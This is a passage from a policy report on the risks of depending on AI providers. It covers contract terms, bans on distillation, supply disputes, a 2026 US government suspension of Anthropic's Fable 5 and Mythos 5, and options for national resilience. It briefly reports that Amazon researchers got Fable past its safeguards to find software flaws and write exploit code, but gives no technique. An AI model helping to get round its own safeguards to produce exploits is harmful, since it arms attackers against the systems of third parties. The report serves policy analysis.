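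Developers can reduce the risk by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to a stronger closed model also get a head start. If open models caught up, customers would have a better alternative to closed providers, but defenders would lose that head start.

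## What providers' terms of service forbid and allow

Moonshot's licence for K3 mostly restricts large hosting companies, but every customer of a closed model accepts a broader contract, usually the provider's standard one. That contract sets how much notice customers get of a price rise, when the provider may cut off their access, and what they may do with the model's answers.

### The standard contracts

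The table compares OpenAI's business agreement from May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* from April 2025. The source for Google's rules on stopping a service is ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing competing models | Customers may not use outputs for this | Customers may not use the service for this, or for any competing product | Customers may not use the service for this |
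| Training other models on outputs | Not forbidden unless the result competes; private classifiers are exempt | Not forbidden unless the result competes | Not forbidden unless the result competes |
| Suspending a customer | Legal duty, broken rules or a security emergency | Similar grounds, or a material rise in Anthropic's costs | Broken rules or an investigation into suspected misconduct |
| Ending service to a customer that has done nothing wrong | Mainly by not renewing, with 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | Google may "stop a service altogether" |
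| Withdrawing a model or feature | Notice of any material reduction; the customer may then leave | No specific clause | Notice where "reasonably possible" |
| Provider training on customers' data | Only if the customer agrees | No | Not on paid services |

OpenAI has used a newer agreement since January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same limits on damages and right to leave. OpenAI's April 2026 contract for the US government repeats the ban on competing models word for word.

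Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's price changes take effect 14 days after it posts them. Anthropic's take effect after 30 days, though the wording is ambiguous and may allow them sooner if Anthropic notifies the customer directly. Both companies normally give 30 days' notice of important changes to the terms. The hypothetical bank described earlier needs four months to change provider, so it would pay a new price for about three months before it could leave.

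A customer that loses its service can recover very little, even if the provider broke the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both cap most claims at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In a sudden cut-off, the bank would lose $20 million and could recover at most $1 million, while the tax ministry would lose $74 million and could recover at most $300,000. The clinics' loss of $250,000 is well below their cap, but both companies exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute.

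Small customers have even less reason to bring a claim. The Nairobi insurer would pay $1,440 a year to summarise 10,000 letters a month with GPT-6.2 Astra, so that is the most it could normally win from OpenAI. A lawyer would probably cost more. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers combine their claims in a class action.

The contracts also give customers some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers own their outputs and promise to defend them against claims that an output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list exceptions, such as outputs that the customer has modified. Permissive open-weight licences usually include no such promise, and its absence matters most to firms that can't afford their own lawyers.

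Contract terms can also rule out an alternative that would work technically. Penda Health's clinical assistant could run on another model, but Google prohibits clinical use of the Gemini API, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Penda would need a different agreement before switching to it. OpenAI describes its services as "not intended for" diagnosis or treatment, but leaves customers responsible for following the law when they use them in health care.

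### The ban on building competitors

The ban on competing models matters most to a company or country that wants to stop renting models and build its own. Distillation is a cheap way to teach a small model a skill by copying it from a larger one. The developer sends the large model many questions, saves the answers, and trains the small model to produce similar ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 100,000 short questions and answers would cost about $2,400. Paying people a dollar for each answer would cost about 40 times as much. The small model would be much less capable than Fable, but it might do one job well.

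OpenAI would let the Nairobi insurer use GPT's outputs to train a model that sorts letters by subject, as long as the insurer didn't distribute or sell that model. Training its own summariser on GPT's summaries would be riskier. OpenAI does not define "compete", but its exemption for private classifiers suggests that even a model used only in-house could count as a competitor.

Anthropic's ban is broader because it covers competing products as well as models. Each new Anthropic product can bring more customers under the ban without any change in its wording. The restriction applies only to customers. In its general API terms, Google (2021) reserved the right to develop products that compete with its customers'.

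Providers justify these bans by saying that copying a model through its outputs would undercut the company that paid to train it. Anthropic, in a statement quoted on Hacker News, describes customers who do this as "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors to our service". The argument is strong against a rival trying to copy a whole frontier model, because investors would be less willing to fund frontier training if competitors could get much of the result for the price of API calls. It is much weaker against a university building a small Kinyarwanda model, which would take little revenue from anyone. None of the three bans makes an exception for small developers or poor countries.

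Developers can still copy from open-weight models whose licences allow it, such as GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence does not restrict training on its outputs. For English, this means copying from a model about half a year behind the frontier. Developers working in Kinyarwanda would lose much more, because closed models have their largest lead in that language. The ban therefore hinders developers most in the languages whose speakers have the strongest reason to build their own models.

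The ban may not hold up in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's outputs, which leaves the provider with little to license. The provider could still sue for breach of contract, but American courts may refuse to let a contract create copyright-like rights that copyright law doesn't grant. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are harder to defend than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts.

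A provider can close an account without going to court, though, so the bank would be unwise to risk its payment checks to test a legal theory. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also lets the company claim lost profits from a customer that breaks the ban, but customers usually can't claim them from OpenAI.

Determined rivals may be harder to deter. In its August 2026 statement on the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI wrote that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI, now part of SpaceX, sells the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

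### Three disputes over supply

Coding tools have produced the clearest disputes, because the companies that supply their models also sell coding tools of their own.

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and after Cognition bought Windsurf in July, Anthropic restored access.

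On August 1, 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

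The third dispute ended without a cut-off. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters, and completed the purchase in August. On August 28, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would withhold future models. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

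On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The existing models had stayed available throughout, and developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices. The new agreement gives the tool OpenAI's newest models and includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs.

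OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned about its terms, but it also had a commercial reason to withdraw from Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that doing so would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. IDC also suggests that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, after cutting off Windsurf in a similar position, to protect its access to computing power from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner.

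European law would not have prevented a provider from cutting off a customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

### How a supplier can hold up a customer

Economists call this kind of risk "hold-up". A customer makes an investment that is worth much more with one supplier than with any other. Once the customer has spent the money, the supplier can demand a larger share of the return.

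Suppose a software company spends $4 million adapting its product to one model. The product would then bring in $10 million before the company pays the model's provider. The company expects to pay the provider $4 million, leaving a profit of $2 million. If it switched to another model after adapting its product, it would have only $3 million left after paying the new provider, not counting the $4 million already spent. The original provider can therefore raise its bill to $7 million before the company would do better to switch. At that price the company loses $1 million overall, but switching would not reduce its loss.

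A company that expects this may not invest, or may first ask for a long contract at a fixed price. The risk of hold-up can therefore reduce the benefits of AI even if no provider raises its prices, because some useful products never get built.

A supplier that also competes with its customer has a further reason to withdraw access. Cutting off a customer normally loses the supplier revenue, but if OpenAI cut off Cursor and some of Cursor's users moved to Codex, OpenAI could recover part of that revenue or even come out ahead.

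All three disputes involved a rival AI developer, either as the customer or as the customer's owner or expected owner. They are poor evidence that a provider would cut off a clinic or an insurer, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't run clinics or sell insurance. Software companies that serve clinics and insurers face a greater risk. OpenAI's *Service terms* now cover versions of ChatGPT for health care and financial services, as well as tools for building websites and managing business listings. A Kenyan start-up that sells a financial assistant built on GPT could end up competing with OpenAI.

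### When a provider retires a model

A provider can also force customers to switch models by retiring the one their software uses. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it gave about ten weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice for GPT-4.5 Preview. Google set the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash on its cloud platform at one year after release.

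The insurer could easily test a new summariser in 60 days. The bank might find that period too short, even if it stayed with the same provider. For firms with many AI products, such as Verint, model retirements can be a regular cost.

Customers often get a better and cheaper model in return, and the provider can reuse the old model's machines. Losing the old version is worst where someone has carefully tested it, as in the clinical trial at Penda.

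The standard contracts offer little help. If OpenAI materially reduces what its service can do, it must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The bank could hardly test a replacement in that time. Leaving may also be expensive for a customer who has committed to spending a minimum amount. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid part falls due at once unless the customer ends the contract "for cause", and OpenAI doesn't specify whether withdrawing a model counts.

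### What large customers can negotiate

Large customers can get better terms by signing their own order form with OpenAI. Under the 2025 agreement, the order form overrides the standard terms, and later changes to those terms don't apply to it unless the law requires them or the customer starts using a new service. Customers that buy through an automated web page aren't protected from later changes in this way.

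The contract that OpenAI uses for the US government shows what a very large customer can get.

| | Standard agreement, May 2025 | US government agreement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price changes | Take effect after 14 days | Clause removed |
| Suspension of service | For legal reasons, broken rules or a security emergency | For legal reasons or a security emergency, and only for as long as necessary |
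| Discontinued service | Customer may leave | Customer may leave and gets a refund for what it has not used |
| Unpaid minimum spending when the contract ends | Usually due at once | Clause removed |
| Service during a dispute | No general duty to continue | OpenAI must keep performing the contract |
| Ban on competing models | Yes | Yes |

Some of these differences come from federal purchasing law, so the government did not necessarily win them by bargaining. Another country could pass similar rules for its own purchases, but OpenAI could decline the sale, and a small country would have less business to offer. Anthropic kept its ban on competing models even in a 2025 version of its terms for US government buyers.

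A custom contract can also give the provider new rights. Cursor's contract with OpenAI provided for 76 days' notice, compared with 30 in Anthropic's standard terms, but it also let OpenAI end the contract because Cursor had a new owner.

Long notice before a cut-off may be the most realistic request for a smaller government. A year's notice would spare the tax ministry most of its loss and cost the provider little, since the ministry would keep paying during that year. A Kenyan health ministry that had to negotiate a higher spending cap with Anthropic could ask for longer notice at the same time.

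## When a government cuts off access

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop a service the same day. Even a year's notice period wouldn't help a customer in that situation.

### From June 12 to July 1

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

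The order still allowed American citizens to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So it switched off both models for everyone.

The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to break into computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique made a "cyber weapon" possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official, quoted by IAPP, called export controls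 "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in its test results, but they were specific, and Amazon and the government had the report they needed to check them.

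The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell how much that dispute influenced the order.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption covered only Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos. Fable's customers had to wait until July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls on both models.

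Fable was slightly less useful when it returned because Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter ending the licence requirement cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

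### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a particular company to get an export licence, without public consultation. The letter cited one provision that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and another that covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

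It is also unclear whether a Fable customer, who sends a prompt and gets text back but never receives the weights, has received an export. The department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated the remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

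Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might give away part of the technology, because customers can distil a model from its answers. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon, could count as controlled technology. The letter, however, restricted the models themselves.

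Anthropic complied with the controls within hours, although their legal basis was weak. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a customer with a winning case would have been without the model while it waited for a court to rule.

### What customers lost

Businesses that had built Fable into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for every tool that might call either model, including software that automatically adopts the newest one. It also warned that customers might need to check their data rules and promises to clients before sending the work to another model.

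Most customers probably lost little, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online and Fable had been on sale for only three days. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that few institutions had come to depend on either of the suspended models. The Nairobi insurer could have changed the model's name in its software and gone on summarising letters that evening under the same contract. The switch would have taken a little work, and for less than three weeks the insurer would have gone without whatever Fable did better than Opus.

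The case therefore provides little evidence of the harm people would suffer if they lost access for a long time to models they had relied on for years. If the order had covered everything Anthropic sells, the hypothetical bank would have needed four months to rebuild its agents around another company's model.

American customers also lost access to Fable, which makes the order look less like a weapon against foreign countries. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. But the first exemption favoured American organisations. Whatever the government intended, it showed that it could make a company withdraw a model worldwide within hours.

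### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 without any such order. The company had shown the government its plans, and officials asked it to start with a small group of customers whose names it had shared with them. The limited release began on June 26 and lasted about two weeks. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the quickest way to a wider release.

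The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes the administration. The paper infers OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best model and had good reason to cooperate.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says a group led by the National Security Agency would write a framework under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

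The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models.

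A 30-day delay would barely affect the insurer. A foreign bank that needs the newest model to defend its systems has a bigger problem, because it cannot find out what would trigger a longer delay or how to qualify for early access.

### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can turn a global network into a source of power. Such networks often have a few hubs that most users must go through. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. When SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, Iran found it much harder to get paid for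 its exports.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to AI, where the hubs are a few companies' models and the clouds that serve them. The June case fits the first part well, because one letter to one developer affected customers in every country, including those who had bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The government had much less control over who lost access than it would in a SWIFT cutoff. SWIFT knows which country a bank is in, but Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, so the order also hit American firms. A government will hesitate to issue an order that does this much damage at home. But future orders could be more precise. The June 26 exemption worked because it applied to chosen organisations. Companies also now have a reason to build nationality checks in case of another order. If providers could sort their customers by nationality in minutes, the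 United States could cut off a single country without disrupting its own firms.

Farrell and Newman are mainly interested in power over other countries, but the US government made its demands of Anthropic, not of a foreign state. US power over the United Arab Emirates is a better example. To get American chips and a huge AI campus, the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

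There are also signs of a mild panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has promised to tell the US government about significant misuse and attempts to get around its safeguards. American officials will therefore learn something about what foreign users do with the model, but Anthropic's published commitments do not offer them access to customers' ordinary requests.

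The theory also predicts that coercion will drive users to look for alternatives. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, thinks the episode helped Chinese competitors. But warnings are easy to make, and better evidence would be governments spending large sums on alternatives, as they did with satellite navigation.

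### GPS and Galileo

Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate. It kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make others build their own systems. America's European allies paid for Galileo because they did not want to rely on its promises, China developed BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

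Keeping up with frontier AI would be much harder. A navigation system that is accurate enough this year will still be accurate enough in five years if its owner replaces the satellites as they wear out. But the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that matched the frontier today would need about 80 times the budget to match it in five years. Costs may well rise more slowly, but even if they only doubled each year, the budget would have to grow 32-fold.

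Using a second system is also easier in navigation than in AI. A phone can combine signals from GPS and Galileo without its owner noticing, whereas the bank would have to retest its agents before relying on a second model.

GPS is free, so the United States lost no sales by degrading it. Anthropic loses revenue when it withdraws a model, which gives it a strong reason to restore access. Woodward and Rogoyski still think promises about AI are harder to trust, because private companies must obey their home government and answer to their shareholders. In June, Anthropic complied at once and then worked to restore access to Fable, so customers saw both the danger and the advantage of depending on a private company.

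The satellite navigation precedent is more encouraging for countries that could never afford their own satellites. Kenya built no navigation system, but many phones in Nairobi can use all four global systems because larger powers did not trust one another enough to share one. Kenyans can similarly already use Chinese open-weight models without having paid to train them.

### How far each protection would have helped

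The table shows what each protection would have done during the June suspension and what it would do if the United States cut a country off from every American model. The costs are rough estimates, mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Protection | June 2026 | Cut-off from all American models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider | Perhaps a refund | Perhaps a refund | Little |
| Treaty with the United States | Perhaps an exemption after two weeks | Depends on the US keeping its promise | Political concessions |
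| American closed model on local servers | No help | No help | Better terms or subsidies to attract the company |
| Open-weight model on local machines | A weaker model that kept working | The same | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Several suppliers | Enough for most work | Enough only if one is outside the US | Testing and maintaining a second model |
| Pooled regional capacity | No help where nobody had built it | A shared open-weight model | Billions for Europe's largest centres |
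| National model | Little beyond what open-weight models offer | The same | Under $10 million to adapt one; over $1 billion to train at the frontier |

**Guarantees of access.** A contract cannot make Anthropic break American law. A month before the order, Leicht's *Cut Off* proposed a stronger arrangement, in which countries would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the power. If the US government intervened, it would face opposition from the companies that had invested in those data centres.

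That might deter a company from leaving for commercial reasons, but the June case shows two weaknesses. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so cutting the electricity could hurt a cloud company more than Anthropic. And Amazon, the kind of company Leicht expects to lobby for foreign access, had produced the report that led to the order.

A treaty could have done more if it had included the published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. It might have put foreign hospitals and banks among the trusted partners of June 26. To keep Fable running on the first evening, Anthropic would also have needed a list of exempt customers and a tested way to shut out everyone else. Exemptions for allies might leave out poor countries. An American rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration soon withdrew, gave preferential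 access to eighteen close allies, none of them in Africa. African governments might get better terms by negotiating together.

If Anthropic had served Fable from a data centre in Nairobi, the order would still have applied. The Atlantic Council explains that US export controls generally apply to the company and its technology, wherever the server is. Requiring American companies to host their models locally could also discourage them from entering small markets.

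An open-weight model running on local machines would have kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and practise switching to them. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so a copy hosted on an American cloud might also become unavailable.

Such a system is expensive if a country uses it only as insurance. Suppose Kenya spent $100 million on one that lasted three years, or about $33 million a year. If the chance of a cut-off were 2 percent a year, the system would have to prevent a loss of about $1.7 billion to pay for itself. That is more than 1 percent of Kenya's annual output, and the country's current use of AI is unlikely to justify the system. A $30 million system that lasted as long would need to prevent a loss of only $500 million, and either system would be better value if government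 offices also used it every day.

**Several suppliers.** In June, a customer could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or stayed with Anthropic and used Opus 4.8. Under a wider ban, the customer would need a supplier outside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two suppliers from different countries and an open-weight model as a fallback. The US government has adopted part of this approach. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

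The bank could prepare by connecting its agents to a second model and testing them on it before losing access to the first. It would have to pay much of the $8 million switching cost in advance, but it would avoid most of the four months' delay. The Atlantic Council warns that Chinese models come with content controls. Even so, the bank would be safer with one American and one Chinese supplier, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut it off at the same time. But a second supplier would not replace Fable for a security team that needed the strongest model available.

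Countries can pool computing capacity regionally. The European Union plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, as part of an effort to raise €200 billion for AI. The African Union has made shared computing a priority, but the Atlantic Council estimates that building this capacity could take five to ten years.

Sharing a computing centre normally saves money because countries need the machines at different times. In a cut-off, every member would need them at once, and a centre built for ordinary demand would be too small. Members would therefore have to agree beforehand whether hospitals, banks or tax offices would get access first.

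**A national model.** A British consortium is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If the British model had been ready in June, it would probably have been weaker than Opus 4.8, which British customers could still use. A national model may be worth having because it handles local languages better, but any good open-weight model would protect against a cut-off about as well.

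Even countries with very large AI budgets remain partly dependent on others. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it still needs American chips.

### The World Bank's middle path

The World Bank advises most developing countries to aim for something between self-sufficiency and reliance on one supplier. It recommends that, where they can, they buy from several suppliers at each level, from chips to models, and make sure the systems work together. It also recommends using open-weight models, setting strong rules for data, helping to write technical standards and forming coalitions with other countries. The Bank accepts that some chokepoints will remain, because removing them all would mean giving up the low costs and strong models that foreign suppliers offer.

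This approach would have worked well in June 2026. A country that followed it would have lost Fable for a few weeks and carried on with other models. The approach would offer less protection against a long ban on chips, since few companies make good ones, and it would help cyber defenders less if their attackers had a stronger model.

Countries can begin without buying any machines. They can find out which models their public services use and test replacements for the models behind the most important services. A ministry that uses a chatbot to answer letters could probably do this in a few days. The hypothetical tax ministry would first have to hire people who could tell whether the replacement was picking out the right returns.

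## Whether dependence weakens later bargaining over AI's gains

Dependence could cost users money even if no provider or government ever cuts them off. The worry is that people who rent AI now will be in a weak position later, when they ask for a share of what it earns. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI will earn large economic rents (profits above what is needed to keep a supplier in business), and providers' home countries will collect most of the tax on them.
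2. Users who rent let their alternatives decay.
3. To get a share of the rents later, through taxes, lower prices or transfers, users will need leverage.
4. Users lose leverage as their alternatives get worse.

If all four are true, renting now makes it harder to redistribute AI's gains later.

### How a worse alternative changes the price

Suppose a service is worth 100 a year to a user and costs the provider 20 to supply, so the two sides have 80 to divide. Without the service, the user could get 60 from an outside option, such as a weaker model or its own staff. The deal therefore creates only 20 more than the outside option. If the two sides split that 20 equally, the user ends up with 70 and the provider with 10.

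If the user's outside option decays to 10, the deal creates 70 more than the user could get alone. Splitting that 70 equally leaves the user with 45 and the provider with 35. The last row of the table adds a rival that sells an equally good service for 25.

| User's outside option | Price | User gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 60 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Worth 10 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Worth 10, but a rival charges 25 | 22.50 | 77.50 | 2.50 |

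The service is the same in the first two rows, but the provider earns 25 more in the second because the user has become worse at doing without it. A trial comparing users with and without the service would show a benefit of 10 in the first row and 35 in the second. A large measured benefit can therefore be a sign of a weak bargaining position.

The equal split is an assumption. In another standard model of bargaining, an outside option matters only if it beats what the user would get anyway. The two sides would normally get 40 each, but a user with an option worth 60 would get 60. If that option fell to 10, the user would get 40, a loss of 20 instead of the 25 under an equal split.

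Even with the decay, renting may have been worthwhile. A user that never rented would have kept its alternative and received 60 a year. Renting yields 10 a year more than that on the good terms and 15 less on the bad ones, so three good years make up for two bad ones. A user that expected the bad terms could also pay to keep its alternative usable, which would be worth up to 25 a year.

Most API customers pay a list price, though, so a customer doesn't pay more just because its own outside option gets worse. The price depends on how many customers are in that position. With no rivals, a provider could charge 40 and keep everyone, or charge 90 and keep only the customers whose outside option is worth 10. It earns 20 per customer at the lower price and 70 at the higher one. If all customers are the same size, the higher price is more profitable once more than about 29 percent of them have the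 poor option. Below that share, customers who could easily leave keep the price down for everyone.

### Who receives the profits

Frontier AI may not earn large rents. A company can have high revenue and no rent if it spends the money on chips, electricity and training. Competition has also passed much of the gain to customers, since the price of a given level of ability keeps falling.

If competition eliminates developers' profits, their suppliers may still collect rents. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note that single companies control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Nvidia dominates the design of those chips. Some of the gain also goes to employees, because leading AI companies pay top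 researchers more than $1 million a year.

A country that only buys AI services can tax very little of the profit from them. In their position paper, *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn that AI companies can move ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries, so even the United States may collect less than people expect. Kenya would collect equally little whether the companies report the profit in California or in a tax haven.

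But Kenya can tax what its own firms and workers gain. At a 30 percent rate, it would collect 21 from the user in the first row of the table and 13.50 from the user in the second. If it could tax the provider's profit at the same rate, it would collect another 3 in the first case and 10.50 in the second. As long as users have good alternatives, Kenya gains more from widespread use of AI than it would from a right to tax OpenAI. The right to tax the provider becomes valuable when those alternatives get worse, which is also when Kenya would find it hardest to win that right.

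### What renting does to users' alternatives

A customer's outside option consists of what the market offers and what the customer can do for itself. The market's offerings have been improving. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year, so a customer that left its provider today could switch to a model much better than the best one of 2023. These alternatives don't depend on whether the customer rents, but they do depend on developers continuing to publish weights.

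Suppose that in a few years the service is worth 200, the outside option is worth 120, and supplying the service still costs 20. An equal split would give the user 150 and the provider 30. The provider's share of the total would have risen from one eighth to one sixth, but the user would have more than twice as much as before. Whether the user's position has weakened depends on whether the user cares more about the amount it receives or its share of the total.

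The user's own skills are more likely to decay, though there is little evidence on this. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their AI assistant, but long reliance on it might still erode their skills. Renting models can teach an organisation how to choose and test them, as it did at Verint. A ministry that had never used a model would still have its examiners, but nobody who could set up an open-weight model.

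Loss of skills is a bigger danger for a country than for any one firm. A bank that stops training junior analysts saves money immediately but bears only part of the later loss, because some of those analysts would have left for other employers. Cutting training may therefore make sense for every bank, even as the country runs short of people who can do the work or check it. Subsidised training would address this shortage more directly than a rule against renting AI models.

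### Taxing tokens

Competition can lower prices without any user having to bargain. Taxes may require bargaining because the provider or its government may resist them, but metered sales at least leave a record of what there is to tax.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. The provider would owe a percentage of each customer's bill to the government of the country where the customer is billed. Providers could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres to a low-tax country, and countries with no AI companies would still receive revenue. A tax on computing would be easier to audit, but most of the money would go to the countries that have the computers.

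Renting makes AI use easier for the user's country to tax, because the country can tax the sale of tokens. A firm that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines buys no tokens, which Irwin and colleagues call a core problem for their proposed tax. They suggest research into monitoring chips, including an international register of advanced ones. The tax would also give firms a reason to stop renting, though probably a weak one. Running K3 on 64 chips costs the same as using the API at about 360,000 letters a day, and a 10 percent tax on the API would lower that break-even point only to about 327,000.

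The proposal also depends on who ends up paying the tax. The table applies a tax of 10 to the user whose outside option is worth 60.

| Situation | User gets | Provider gets | Treasury gets | User's country in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated price, no tax | 70 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Negotiated price, tax of 10 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| List price stays at 30, tax of 10 added | 60 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
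| Competition has cut the price to cost, no tax | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Competition has cut the price to cost, tax of 10 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 80 |

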